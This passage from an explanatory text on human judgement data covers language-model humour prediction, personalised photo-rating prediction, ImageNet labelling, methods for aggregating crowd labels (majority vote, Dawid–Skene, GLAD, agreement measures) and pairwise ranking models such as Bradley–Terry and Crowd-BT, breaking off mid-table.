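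The models agreed with one another much more than with the players. Two different models chose the same card in 21–45% of rounds, and a single model repeated its own choice in 50–63%. Fettach and colleagues suggest that the models have converged on a shared sense of humour that differs from people's, but the agreement rates alone do not show this. In the invented game, two programs that always chose the most popular card would agree with each other 100% of the time and with the players only 25% of the time, the highest rate either could reach.

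Their other findings support the idea more directly. The models did worse than the tally and also chose different subjects from the players. Four of the five chose cards about bodily functions in 31–40% of rounds, compared with 21% for players. All five chose fewer cards about politics and society (6–8%, compared with 14%) and fewer about identity (3–5%, compared with 10%). The researchers think safety training may have made the models less likely to choose such cards. Some choices had little to do with humour, since DeepSeek tended strongly to choose the third card and Grok the last.

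The instructions included no examples of what players had liked, so the study measured the models' default judgements. A model fine-tuned on the 84,110 rounds might do better than the tally, as GPT-4o improved with the caption crowd's votes.

### Reasoning and model judges

Better reasoning did not always bring better predictions of humour, at least among the models of 2025. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 23 difficult tests, includes one in which the model reads a description of a cartoon and chooses the funniest caption, with a 10% chance of guessing correctly. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 23%, while DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to do so, scored 20% and 16%. But on a test of counting objects in a long list, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o scored 6.5%.

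With 200 caption questions, the differences between the three models could be partly chance, but they show no sign of the huge gain seen in counting. This fits Wei's argument about checkable answers. Results from the caption contest are similar. On the easier crowd pairs, o1 scored 69.0% and the later o3 scored 69.1%, although the two studies used somewhat different pairs. All these models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

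Researchers also use language models to judge jokes written by other models. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) compared two such judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with three people on 90 pairs of jokes. They chose pairs in which both jokes were reasonably funny, so that the choice was not obvious. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.416 among the three people and 0.432 when Llama was added, so Llama agreed with the people about as well as another person would. Alpha between the two models was 0.505, higher than among the people.

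The same researchers, Ajayi and Mitra, found weaker agreement in another experiment, reported in *HumorGen* (2026). Three people all agreed on only 31.7% of 60 pairs of jokes. The Llama judge matched the people's consensus on 58.3% of pairs (35 of 60) and their individual votes 52.4% of the time. The researchers describe the 58.3% as well above chance, but that is doubtful if most votes were for one joke or the other. Random guessing would then match the consensus on about half the pairs, and would match 35 or more about one time in eight. When people disagree this much, 60 pairs are too few to show whether a judge is any good.

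### Average taste and individual taste in photographs

Humour studies often run average taste and individual taste together, but research on beauty treats predicting them as separate problems.

The average rating from many people is easier to predict than one person's rating. AVA, a standard dataset for studying average ratings, was published in 2012 and has more than 250,000 photographs from an online photography contest, each with about 200 ratings from 1 to 10. With that many ratings, the average is stable, and a program can learn which photographs tend to score well. A program has much less to learn from when predicting one person's ratings, since few people will rate more than a few hundred pictures, and they may rate the same picture differently the next time.

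In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested how well a system could predict an individual's ratings of photographs. They had 30 people rate 300 photographs each, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The photographs were portraits and pictures of animals, scenes, buildings and plants, with equal numbers of generally unpopular, middling and popular ones. The system could learn from 255 of a person's ratings and then had to predict the other 45.

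It made its predictions in several steps:

1. A neural network learned from the average ratings of a large collection of photographs and then from the person's own ratings.
2. A language model interviewed the person about the subjects, stories, art and everyday scenes they liked or disliked.
3. Using the interview and the photographs that the system had misjudged so far, the language model proposed new features in words, and a second model scored how well each one fitted each photograph.
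4. A final program combined these scores with the neural network's prediction.

The system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the neural network alone. Nearly all of the overall accuracy was already available from ratings, since adding the interview and the verbal features reduced the error by only about 2%. These additions helped most with the photographs a person loved, reducing the average error by 21% for the 59 test ratings of 5.

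More than two weeks later, the researchers asked everyone to rate the 45 test photographs again. The system's predictions were closer to people's first ratings than their second ratings were. Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI system may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than the same person can later.

This is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose that each rating is the person's lasting opinion plus some noise from mood or attention. A program that knew the lasting opinion exactly would miss the first rating only by the noise in that rating, while the person's second rating would differ from the first by the noise in both. If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, the average difference between the two ratings is √2, or about 1.41, times the program's average error. With noise of 0.5 points on average, the perfect program misses by 0.5 and the person's second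 rating by 0.71, so a program that misses by 0.6 does better than the person but is still some way from perfect. A program can also reduce its error by predicting middling marks, whereas people rating a photograph again have no reason to do so.

People's predictions of one another had the largest errors in the study. Each participant studied the 255 ratings and the interview notes of five others, then predicted how those five would mark the test photographs. Using the average mark that the other 29 participants gave each photograph would have been more accurate.

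Abe and colleagues think that people's own taste biased their predictions. They compared each prediction error with the difference between the predictor's own mark and the other person's. In almost every case, people who liked a photograph more than the other person did also tended to predict too high a mark. The explanation is plausible, but the test would usually show this pattern even without this bias, because both quantities subtract the other person's mark. For example, someone who predicted 3 for every photograph would guess too low whenever the other person gave a 5, and would usually have rated that photograph below 5 themselves.

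The participants were all in their twenties, and 25 of the 30 were men, so the exact errors may differ for other people. The choice of photographs may also affect the errors, because people's tastes differ more over abstract paintings than over faces or scenes.

### Data from the target audience

The best predictors in these studies had learned from choices made by the people whose taste they were predicting, or by people much like them. Data from a slightly different audience seem to help less. Vural and colleagues trained their largest model on the kinds of task that Hessel and colleagues had built from the finalists. Its score on the finalist ranking benchmark rose from 55.6% to 76.1%. On the easier crowd pairs it rose from 53.7% to 62.6%, and on the harder ones only from 50.3% to 50.9%. GPT-4o, which Zhou and colleagues had trained on the crowd's ranking, gained 15.1 points on the easier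 pairs and 9.3 on the harder ones. The models and training methods differed too much for an exact comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that learning to pick finalists only partly teaches a model what the crowd likes.

Such data can require many more human judgements than their size suggests. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as small-scale, and they trained on only 5,580 pairs, but those pairs came from captions that the crowd had already ranked. Contests in the collection that Hessel and colleagues used received about 445,000 ratings each, and at that rate the 279 training contests represent about 124 million ratings. Far fewer might be enough to separate a top-ten caption from number 1000, but putting captions ranked 30 and 300 in the right order takes more ratings because they are closer together.

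Few audiences have left a record like that. Zhou and colleagues ask how anyone could collect comparable data for musical composition or architecture, where judgement is specialised and communities differ. The photograph study suggests a way to begin with less data from each audience, by training a program on a large collection of other people's ratings and then adjusting it with a few hundred from the person or group in question. An animal shelter could make that adjustment with its visitors' choices between dog photographs, since using the staff's choices would train the program to predict what the staff like.

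## How repeated labels are combined into one

When several people label the same item, their answers often differ, so the requester needs a rule for combining them into one label, a step called *aggregation*. An average may be enough for matters of taste, but some questions, such as a dog's breed, have a right answer. For these, a good rule finds the right answer as often as possible from as few paid labels as possible.

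### How ImageNet got its labels

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the categories for *ImageNet* from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges the meanings in a hierarchy. "Husky", for example, comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". They wanted 500 to 1,000 photographs for each meaning. To find candidates, they typed each name and its synonyms into several image search engines, sometimes adding a broader word ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them over 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

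To sort the candidate images for ImageNet, each Mechanical Turk worker read a definition, looked at a set of images and marked the ones that contained the object. Players of the ESP Game had to think of the words themselves, and they mostly typed general ones such as "bird" rather than "sparrow". A player's "bank" could also mean a river bank or a financial institution, whereas an ImageNet worker had the definition on the screen.

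The number of votes depended on the category. At least ten workers voted on each image in a small sample, and from this sample the researchers estimated how likely an image was to be right after any combination of votes. Workers then voted on each remaining image until its chance of being right reached a set threshold. These are some of the estimates for two categories:

| Votes so far | Chance that it is a cat | Chance that it is a Burmese cat |
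|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 1 no | 7% | 23% |
| 2 no | 2% | 12% |

Three yes votes that an image shows a Burmese cat leave more doubt than two yes votes that it shows a cat, so the system bought more votes for the harder category.

A separate group of people checked 80 ImageNet categories and found that 99.7% of the images were in the correct category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the same rate for the contest's test photographs, with 5 errors in 1,500. These figures cover only the accepted images, so they don't count good photographs that the voting rejected. Later checks of finished datasets found further kinds of error.

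### Majority voting

The simplest rule is to take the most common answer. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right in two cases:

- all three are right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- exactly two are right, which can happen in three ways: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384

Together these make 0.896, so three people who are each right 80% of the time are right 89.6% of the time as a group. For five people, the same sum covers no mistakes, one or two, and comes to 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205, or 94.2%. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives the general formula. For an odd number *n* of annotators with accuracy *p*, it adds up C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁿ⁻ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁱ for every number of mistakes *i* from 0 to (*n* − 1)/2, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* people are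 wrong.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

The last row shows that extra votes make the combined label less accurate when annotators are wrong more often than right. This can easily happen with a trick question, such as whether a whale-like fish is a whale. When annotators are right exactly 50% of the time, extra votes don't change the accuracy. If a question has many options, the right answer can still win with 40% of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered over nine others.

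All these figures depend on people making their errors independently. Suppose everyone labels the same four photographs out of five correctly and mistakes the fifth, a wolf, for a dog. Each person is still right 80% of the time, but a majority vote is no more accurate, however many people vote.

Real crowds fall somewhere between these extremes. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, each with about 51 labels. The annotators were right 94.9% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the most common answer would have been right for practically every photograph, but it was wrong for 78 of them (0.78%). For those photographs, either many people made the same mistake or the answer key was wrong.

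Majority voting also does not account for how common each answer is. If three independent annotators, each with 80% accuracy, label 1,000 photographs from a search for "dog", and only 100 of them show a dog, the majority accepts about 90 of those 100. It also accepts about 94 of the other 900, so more than half of the accepted photographs have no dog in them. Accepting a photograph only if all three annotators say yes lets in about 7 wrong ones and raises the overall accuracy from 89.6% to 94.4%.

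Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out exactly when this problem arises. If the questions are yes-or-no and all annotators have the same error rate on both kinds of item, no rule can beat majority voting as long as each answer's share of the items is larger than that error rate. When half the photographs show dogs, this condition holds for any annotators who do better than guessing. In the example, dogs make up only 10% of the photographs and the annotators are wrong 20% of the time, so a stricter rule does better.

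The stricter rule also rejects about half the photographs that do show dogs. ImageNet could lose many of them because it had 10,000 candidates for each category and needed at most 1,000 photographs. A picture library would need a less strict rule if it wanted searches to find every dog in its collection.

### Giving better annotators more weight

Majority voting gives everyone an equal say, which wastes information if some people are known to be better than others. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time says that a dog is breed A, and two who are right 60% of the time say it is breed B. The two breeds are equally common, and nobody considers any other. There are two possibilities:

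- if the dog is an A, the first annotator is right and the others are wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- if the dog is a B, the first is wrong and the others are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The first number is four times the second, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the dog is an A, even though the majority label is B.

The same calculation works as a weighted vote in which each person's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of their accuracy to their error rate. The strong annotator's weight is log(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2, and each weak one's is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, so it takes six weak annotators to outvote the strong one. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

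Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tried a weighted vote on Mechanical Turk. They measured each worker's reliability on examples that experts had already labelled, then used it to weight that worker's votes on other examples. Compared with a simple majority, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two events came first.

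ImageNet's yes votes combined almost exactly as this rule predicts. One yes vote gave an image an 85% chance of showing a cat, or odds of 5.7 to 1. If the odds started even, a second independent yes should raise them to 5.7 × 5.7, or 32 to 1, which matches the 97% in the table. The no votes fit less well. One no vote left a 7% chance of a cat, so a second independent no should have left about 0.6%, but the table has 2%. For Burmese cats, the rule predicts 8% after two no votes, and the table has 12%. Presumably some cats were so well hidden that several workers missed them.

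A single accuracy figure can also leave out useful detail. An annotator who calls nearly every four-legged animal a dog might say "dog" for 98% of dogs and 40% of other animals. A "dog" label from this annotator multiplies the odds that the animal is a dog by only 2.45 (0.98 ÷ 0.40), but a "not a dog" label multiplies the odds that it isn't by 30 (0.60 ÷ 0.02). The fuller method therefore gives each annotator a table of error rates, showing how often they give each answer to each kind of item. If the labels were breeds, the table could show that an annotator often calls a malamute a husky but never a beagle.

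### Working out error rates without an answer key

Requesters usually hire annotators because they don't have the right answers, so they can't look up anyone's error rates. Doctors had the same difficulty with patient records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true condition. With the true labels, estimating the error rates would be simple counting, and with the error rates, the true labels would follow from the odds. The method starts with a guess at the labels and alternates between the two:

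1. Give every item a provisional label by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional labels and fill in their table of error rates. Count how common each label is.
3. Use these tables and frequencies to recalculate the odds for every item. An item can be 80% dog and 20% not dog, in which case it counts as four-fifths of a dog in the next round.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

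For example, Ana, Ben and Cy each label the same 10,000 photographs, half of which show a dog. Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cy are each right 60% of the time, whether or not the photograph shows a dog, and their mistakes are independent. The library doesn't know how accurate each of them is. It can see only that all three agree on 3,400 photographs, that Ana is in the minority on 1,800, and that Ben and Cy are each in the minority on 2,400.

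If the majority is always right, Ana's accuracy is 82% and the others' is 76%. These figures give Ana a 31% chance of being right when the other two disagree with her, so she counts as partly right on those 1,800 photographs in the next round. Her chance rises to 41% in the second round and passes 50% in the sixth. The estimates settle at the true accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, but only after hundreds of rounds. (Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure".) Ana's chance of being right against the other two is then 80%, the same 4 to 1 odds as in the earlier example. The new rule, which in effect always follows Ana, labels 90% of the photographs correctly, compared with 79.2% for majority voting.

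The method can identify Ana as the most accurate of the three from how often they agree. People who are often right tend to agree with one another because they give the same correct answers. Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of the photographs and with Cy on 58%, but Ben and Cy agree with each other on only 52%.

The method needs many labels from each person to estimate their error rates. On 100 photographs, the gap between 58% and 52% would be six photographs, which could easily be chance. Many workers on Mechanical Turk label very few items, and in Snow and colleagues' sentence task, a large number stopped at the minimum of 20 examples. Estimates of such workers' error rates are mostly guesswork, especially when there are many categories.

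Shared mistakes do more damage. If Ben and Cy learned their breeds from the same faulty book, they would agree with each other more than with Ana, and the method would rate her as the bad annotator. It can then do worse than majority voting, because it also discounts Ana's labels on photographs that only Ben or only Cy got wrong.

If all the method's estimates were reversed, so that every "dog" became "not a dog" and every accuracy of 90% became 10%, the answers the library received would be just as likely. Starting from the majority vote normally leads the method to the sensible version, but not if most of the majority's labels are wrong.

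### Allowing for hard items

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that every photograph of a dog is equally easy to recognise. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped this assumption in a method called GLAD, which estimates the label and difficulty of each image and the skill of each annotator together. The chance of a correct answer is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*skill* × *ease*))

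where *ease* is a positive number that is close to zero for very hard images. An annotator with a skill of 1 is right 88% of the time when ease is 2, but only 55% when ease is 0.2. With a skill of 3, the figures are 99.8% and 65%. A mistake on a blurred photograph therefore does little harm to an annotator's estimated skill, while a mistake on an easy one does a lot.

Whitehill and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated annotators and 1,000 images. All the annotators labelled the easy half correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but the results only make sense if the ratio is reversed, since the majority would almost never be wrong with 48 annotators who were 95% accurate. The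 simulation also suited GLAD, because the images differed in difficulty, which GLAD allows for.

One test of GLAD used labels from 20 workers, who judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, which shows in the muscles around the eyes. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, ten more photographs than majority voting, which agreed with them on 71.9%. Answering "not genuine" every time would have scored 63.8%. When the researchers added artificial annotators who usually gave the opposite of the right answer, GLAD estimated their skill as negative and reversed their votes, while the accuracy of majority voting fell steeply.

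In GLAD, a person with positive skill always has a better than even chance of being right, so a hard image can reduce people to guessing but can't mislead most of them. Psychologists who study exams use formulas that subtract difficulty from ability instead of multiplying skill by ease. Under these formulas, someone with an ability of 1 has a 12% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 3, so they allow for a photograph of a wolf that nearly everyone takes for a dog. But such a photograph is still hard to find without an answer key, because its labels look just like those for an easy picture of a dog.

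### How much the rule matters in practice

Wullschleger and colleagues compared the exam formulas with majority voting, Dawid–Skene, GLAD and others on six collections of real labels with known answers. The exam formulas did best on four, but only by small margins. Dawid–Skene was strong on photographs of easily confused animals, where it helps to know which animals each person mixes up.

Purificato and colleagues also used real data, and their results suggest that the choice of rule for combining labels matters most when there are few labels per item. One rule they tested estimates each annotator's reliability in rounds and weights the votes accordingly. It did no better than majority voting on two collections with 20 labels per item. On the four collections with three to five labels per item, it beat majority voting by 1.0, 1.7, 2.3 and 9.2 percentage points.

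The largest of these gains, from 70.7% to 79.9%, was on a collection of 700 pieces of music whose genres were labelled by 44 people. Wullschleger and colleagues used the same collection and found that the majority vote did worse (69.7%) than the average annotator (73.3%). This can happen because the average counts every annotator equally, while some people labelled far more pieces than others. If the people who labelled the most are among the least accurate, they can make the majority wrong on many pieces.

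Better labels do not always make a better program. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes programs trained to sort shop products into categories, using labels combined from simulated votes. For one type of program, Dawid–Skene labels raised the score by 1.2 to 1.8 points out of 100 compared with majority labels. For a simpler type, which could not have scored much higher even with perfect labels, the choice of rule changed the score by less than one point.

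Majority voting is hard to improve on when each item has many labels and the annotators are of similar quality. Weighting is worthwhile when each item has few labels, the annotators differ a lot in quality, and each has labelled enough items to reveal the difference.

### Checking the annotators

Requesters also try to prevent bad labels, for example with qualifying tests like those on Mechanical Turk. Workers who pass have shown that they can do the task, but they may no longer be careful by the five-hundredth photograph. Attention checks, such as an item that says "whatever this picture shows, answer no", help identify workers who have stopped reading, but not attentive workers who don't know a husky from a malamute.

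Gold questions, whose answers the requester already knows, can test both skill and care, provided workers can't tell them from the ordinary items. A longer test can better separate guessers from accurate workers. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10 on yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, but someone with 80% accuracy passes only 68% of the time, so the test rejects about a third of the workers the requester would like to keep. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, guessers pass 5.8% of the time and people with 80% accuracy pass 91% of the time. However, each extra gold question costs money, because the requester pays for a label it already has.

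The answers to gold questions can be wrong. In one task set by Snow and colleagues, workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 sentences. The workers' majority answer differed from the experts' label on only one sentence, about an Egyptian president visiting Libya. The experts had labelled him the head of a company, and the nine out of ten workers who chose a different meaning were right. If that sentence had been a gold question, it would have counted against the nine good workers and in favour of the careless one.

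Voting and gold questions work poorly when good answers are never exactly alike. ImageNet also needed boxes drawn tightly around objects, and no two people draw quite the same box. Russakovsky and colleagues describe dividing the job among three workers: one drew a single box, another checked that it was tight, and a third checked whether every object of that kind had a box. Both checks are yes-or-no questions, so they could include gold questions. Checking a box is also much quicker than drawing one, which made this method cheaper than having several people draw the same box and comparing the results. In a test on ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate, and 97.9% of the images had no box missing.

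A weighted vote makes it less urgent to remove bad workers, because workers who guess get a weight near zero, and workers who misread the instructions and answer everything backwards can still be useful.

### Measuring agreement

Without gold questions, requesters often look at how much the annotators agree. The percentage of items they agree on can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each find a dog in 10 of 100 photographs, but only two of those photographs are the same. Each person finds a dog in eight photographs where the other doesn't, so they disagree on 16 photographs and still agree on 84% of them overall.

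An agreement of 84% sounds good, but two people who handed out ten "dog" labels each at random would agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so these two people hardly agree at all about which photographs show a dog.

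Kappa compares two people who have labelled the same items. *Krippendorff's alpha*, which Ajayi and Mitra used in their joke comparisons, works for any number of people, even if each has labelled only some of the items. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two people above, it is 0.12. Alpha can also treat 4 against 5 on a scale as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

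High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct. For example, two volunteers who have never heard of malamutes might be asked "Is this a husky?" about ten photographs, which show five huskies, three malamutes and two beagles. Both say yes to the huskies and malamutes and no to the beagles. They agree every time, so their kappa is 1, but both are wrong about the three malamutes. A breeder who gets all ten right agrees with each volunteer on only seven, for a kappa of 0.4. A majority vote among the three would label the malamutes as huskies, and a requester who removed the person who disagreed most often would lose the breeder's correct labels.

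Low agreement is also hard to interpret. It can come from carelessness, unclear instructions or a question that has more than one reasonable answer.

### How many non-experts replace an expert

Snow and colleagues tested how many ordinary workers it takes to match an expert. Mechanical Turk workers read 100 newspaper headlines and rated each for six emotions, from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative it was. Each headline received ten ratings on each scale, and all 7,000 ratings cost two dollars. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. The researchers measured how closely one expert's ratings followed the average of the other experts' ratings, then how many workers' ratings they had to average to follow the experts equally closely.

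On average, it took the combined labels of four workers to match one expert, but the number varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers did not match one expert.

"Four workers equal one expert" is easy to misread because it compares an average with a single person. Averaging removes much of the noise in anyone's ratings, so an average of four experts would also have beaten one. Matching one expert was also not a very high standard, since for the six emotions an expert's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.58 with those of the other experts. Experts agreed more when judging whether one sentence followed from another, and there the crowd fell slightly short. Ten workers voting together were right 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such pairs.

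Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the ratings. For five of the seven scales, the program did better when trained on one worker's rating per headline than on one expert's. They suggest this is because the workers' ratings came from several people whose biases partly cancelled out, while the expert's ratings all shared one person's bias. But both versions predicted poorly, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12.

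### More labels or more items

A requester with a fixed budget has to choose between getting another label for an item that already has one and labelling a new item. Sheng and colleagues studied this choice with 12 standard datasets. They hid the correct labels, simulated annotators who gave the correct label with a fixed probability, and trained a program on the simulated labels.

When new items cost nothing beyond the label, whether it was better to relabel old items or label new ones depended on how accurate the labels were and how many items the program already had. With 100 items and annotators who were right 60% of the time, relabeling was better, because a program learns little from labels that are nearly random. With 50 items and 80% accuracy, labeling new items was better, because the program had too few examples and the combined labels soon became so accurate that further relabeling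 added little.

Relabelling looks better when items are expensive, for instance if someone has to go out and take each photograph. If an item costs 3 units and a label costs 1, then 8,000 units buy either 2,000 items with one label each or 1,000 items with five. With labellers who are right 60% of the time, 60% of the single labels would be correct, compared with 68.3% of the combined labels. Sheng and colleagues found that programs trained on the smaller, cleaner set did better on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

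Giving every item the same number of labels wastes labels on items that are already settled. One alternative, relabelling the items on which annotators disagree most, worked badly. If annotators are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 yes votes and 400 no votes is almost certainly a yes, but this method keeps collecting votes on it because the votes are split. It passes over an item with three yes votes and no others, although there is nearly a one in four chance that the correct label is no.

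Estimating how likely more votes were to overturn the current majority worked better. This estimate takes into account the number of votes as well as the split. Across the 12 datasets, with 60% accuracy, it raised the trained program's average score to 76.4%, from 73.7% when labels were spread evenly. Choosing items that the program itself was unsure about gave 78.8%, and combining the two methods gave 79.5%.

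The simulated annotators were all equally good, made independent mistakes and found every item equally hard, so buying enough labels would always have revealed the right answer. With real annotators, some of the items that receive the most labels may be ones that most people get wrong, and for those it would be better to ask an expert than to buy more labels.

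## How pairwise comparisons become a ranking

Voting works for questions that have a right answer, such as a dog's breed, but there is no right answer when an animal shelter wants to rank forty photographs of a dog from best to worst. The shelter could average annotators' marks out of ten for each photograph. It could also show people two photographs at a time and ask which is better, but then it needs a way to turn wins and losses into scores.

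### Marks against comparisons

A mark depends partly on the photograph and partly on the habits of the person giving it. Suppose Ana's marks all fall between 6 and 9, and Ben's between 2 and 5. If they mark different photographs, Ana's lowest-marked photograph will still beat Ben's highest. Subtracting each person's average mark helps only if they judged a similar mix of photographs. Marks also drift, because somebody who gives an early photograph 9 out of 10 has little room left for better ones. In a comparison, the same person judges both photographs at the same time, so strictness or generosity affects both equally.

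*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) adds that comparisons are quicker and easier to make. They can also separate items on a fine scale, such as the 12 American school grades for reading difficulty, where annotators would struggle to choose between grade 7 and grade 8.

One disadvantage of pairwise comparisons is the number of possible questions. A set of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 780 for the shelter's forty photographs and almost 18 million for 6,000 cartoon captions.

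A comparison also doesn't show whether either item is any good. Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015), in *Humor in Collective Discourse*, therefore let workers answer "both are funny" or "neither is funny" when they compared two captions from the *New Yorker* contest. Most of the captions were picked by simple automatic methods for finding funny entries, but some came from websites that collect deliberately unfunny ones. The unfunny captions lost by an average of only 0.09 votes out of seven, presumably because many of the captions they were compared with were weak too.

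The workers often disagreed. One caption led by at least four votes in only 36.9% of the 15,154 pairs. Seven people choosing at random would produce such a lead 12.5% of the time, so the workers shared some taste, but not much.

### Thurstone's idea and the Bradley–Terry formula

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that an item makes a slightly different impression each time somebody judges it. The impression is the item's underlying score plus random variation, and people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression. If two items have similar scores, the winner will often change from one comparison to the next, but a much better item will nearly always win. The share of comparisons that one item wins against another therefore indicates how far apart their scores are.

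In the simplest version, every item's impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance that X beats Y is

Φ((*score of X* − *score of Y*) ÷ √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula in 1952 that is easier to calculate. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that X beats Y is

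*strength of X* ÷ (*strength of X* + *strength of Y*)

The Bradley-Terry model treats each comparison as a raffle between two items, where each item's chance of winning is its share of their combined tickets. Suppose photograph A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 7 of 10. If C has 3 tickets, B needs 7 to win 70% of the time against C, and A needs 28 to win 80% of the time against B. A should then beat C in 28 of 31 comparisons, or about 90%, although nobody has compared those two. Thurstone's formula gives 91%. Chen and colleagues note that the two methods usually perform about equally well.

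The logarithm of an item's strength is usually called its score. The difference between two items' scores determines the chance that one beats the other, so adding 5 to every score leaves these chances unchanged.

The model can predict results for pairs that nobody has compared, so the shelter doesn't need comparisons for all 780 pairs. But ten comparisons per pair are too few for a reliable prediction. A rough 95% range for A's chance of beating C runs from 54% to 99%.

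Real results rarely fit perfectly. Suppose people now compare A with C, and A wins only 7 of 10. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results, so the program chooses the strengths that make the whole record most likely. It then predicts that A beats B 71% of the time, B beats C 61% and A beats C 79%. These predictions still give A 15 wins out of 20, as in the record, but each is about nine percentage points off.

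The calculation fails if an item has won every comparison, because a higher score would always fit the record better. The same happens if a group of items has won every comparison against items outside the group. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding an imaginary item and giving every real item one win and one loss against it.

Ties need their own rule because the formula allows only a win or a loss. Suppose A wins four comparisons, B wins two and four are tied. Dropping the ties gives A 67% of the wins, while counting each tie as half a win for both gives A 60%. A model can also treat a tie as a third outcome that is most likely when the strengths are close. None of these rules can show whether two tied photographs are both good or both bad.

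### Allowing for unreliable annotators

The basic formula counts everybody's choices equally. The method of Chen and colleagues, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a quality between 0 and 1, the chance that they report the true preference. If A should beat B 80% of the time, an annotator with a quality of 0.9 will choose A with a chance of

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

As in a weighted vote on labels, people who guess (a quality of 0.5) have no effect on the result, and Crowd-BT in effect reverses the choices of people who are nearly always wrong. It alternates between estimating the scores and estimating each person's quality, much as the Dawid–Skene method does for labels.

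In simulations with 100 items and an average annotator quality of 0.67, Crowd-BT put 86.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 80.0% for the basic model. When the average quality was 0.33, Crowd-BT got only 10.9% right, an almost reversed ranking, because its starting estimates treated every annotator as reliable. Testing each annotator on five gold questions first raised this to 89.7%.

The improvement on real data was smaller. Chen and colleagues had 624 people make 12,728 comparisons of reading difficulty among 491 documents. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the basic model. Most annotators were reliable, and they made only about 20 comparisons each, so Crowd-BT had few mistakes to correct and little evidence about who had made them.

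Crowd-BT can also choose which pair to ask about next and whom to ask. Chen and colleagues report that this achieved 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the cost. The best accuracy was 69.8%, so this is a modest result of about 63%, compared with 50% for a random order.

Assuming that each pair has one true order is reasonable for reading difficulty but not for taste. If most annotators like bright photographs and a few consistently prefer dark ones, Crowd-BT may treat the few as answering backwards and count their votes for dark photographs as votes for bright ones.

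### Preferences that run in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a single scale can describe everybody's preferences. Suppose Ana ranks three photographs in the order A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cy ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but their choices combine like this:

| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | A |
| Ben | B | B | C |
| Cy | A | C | C |
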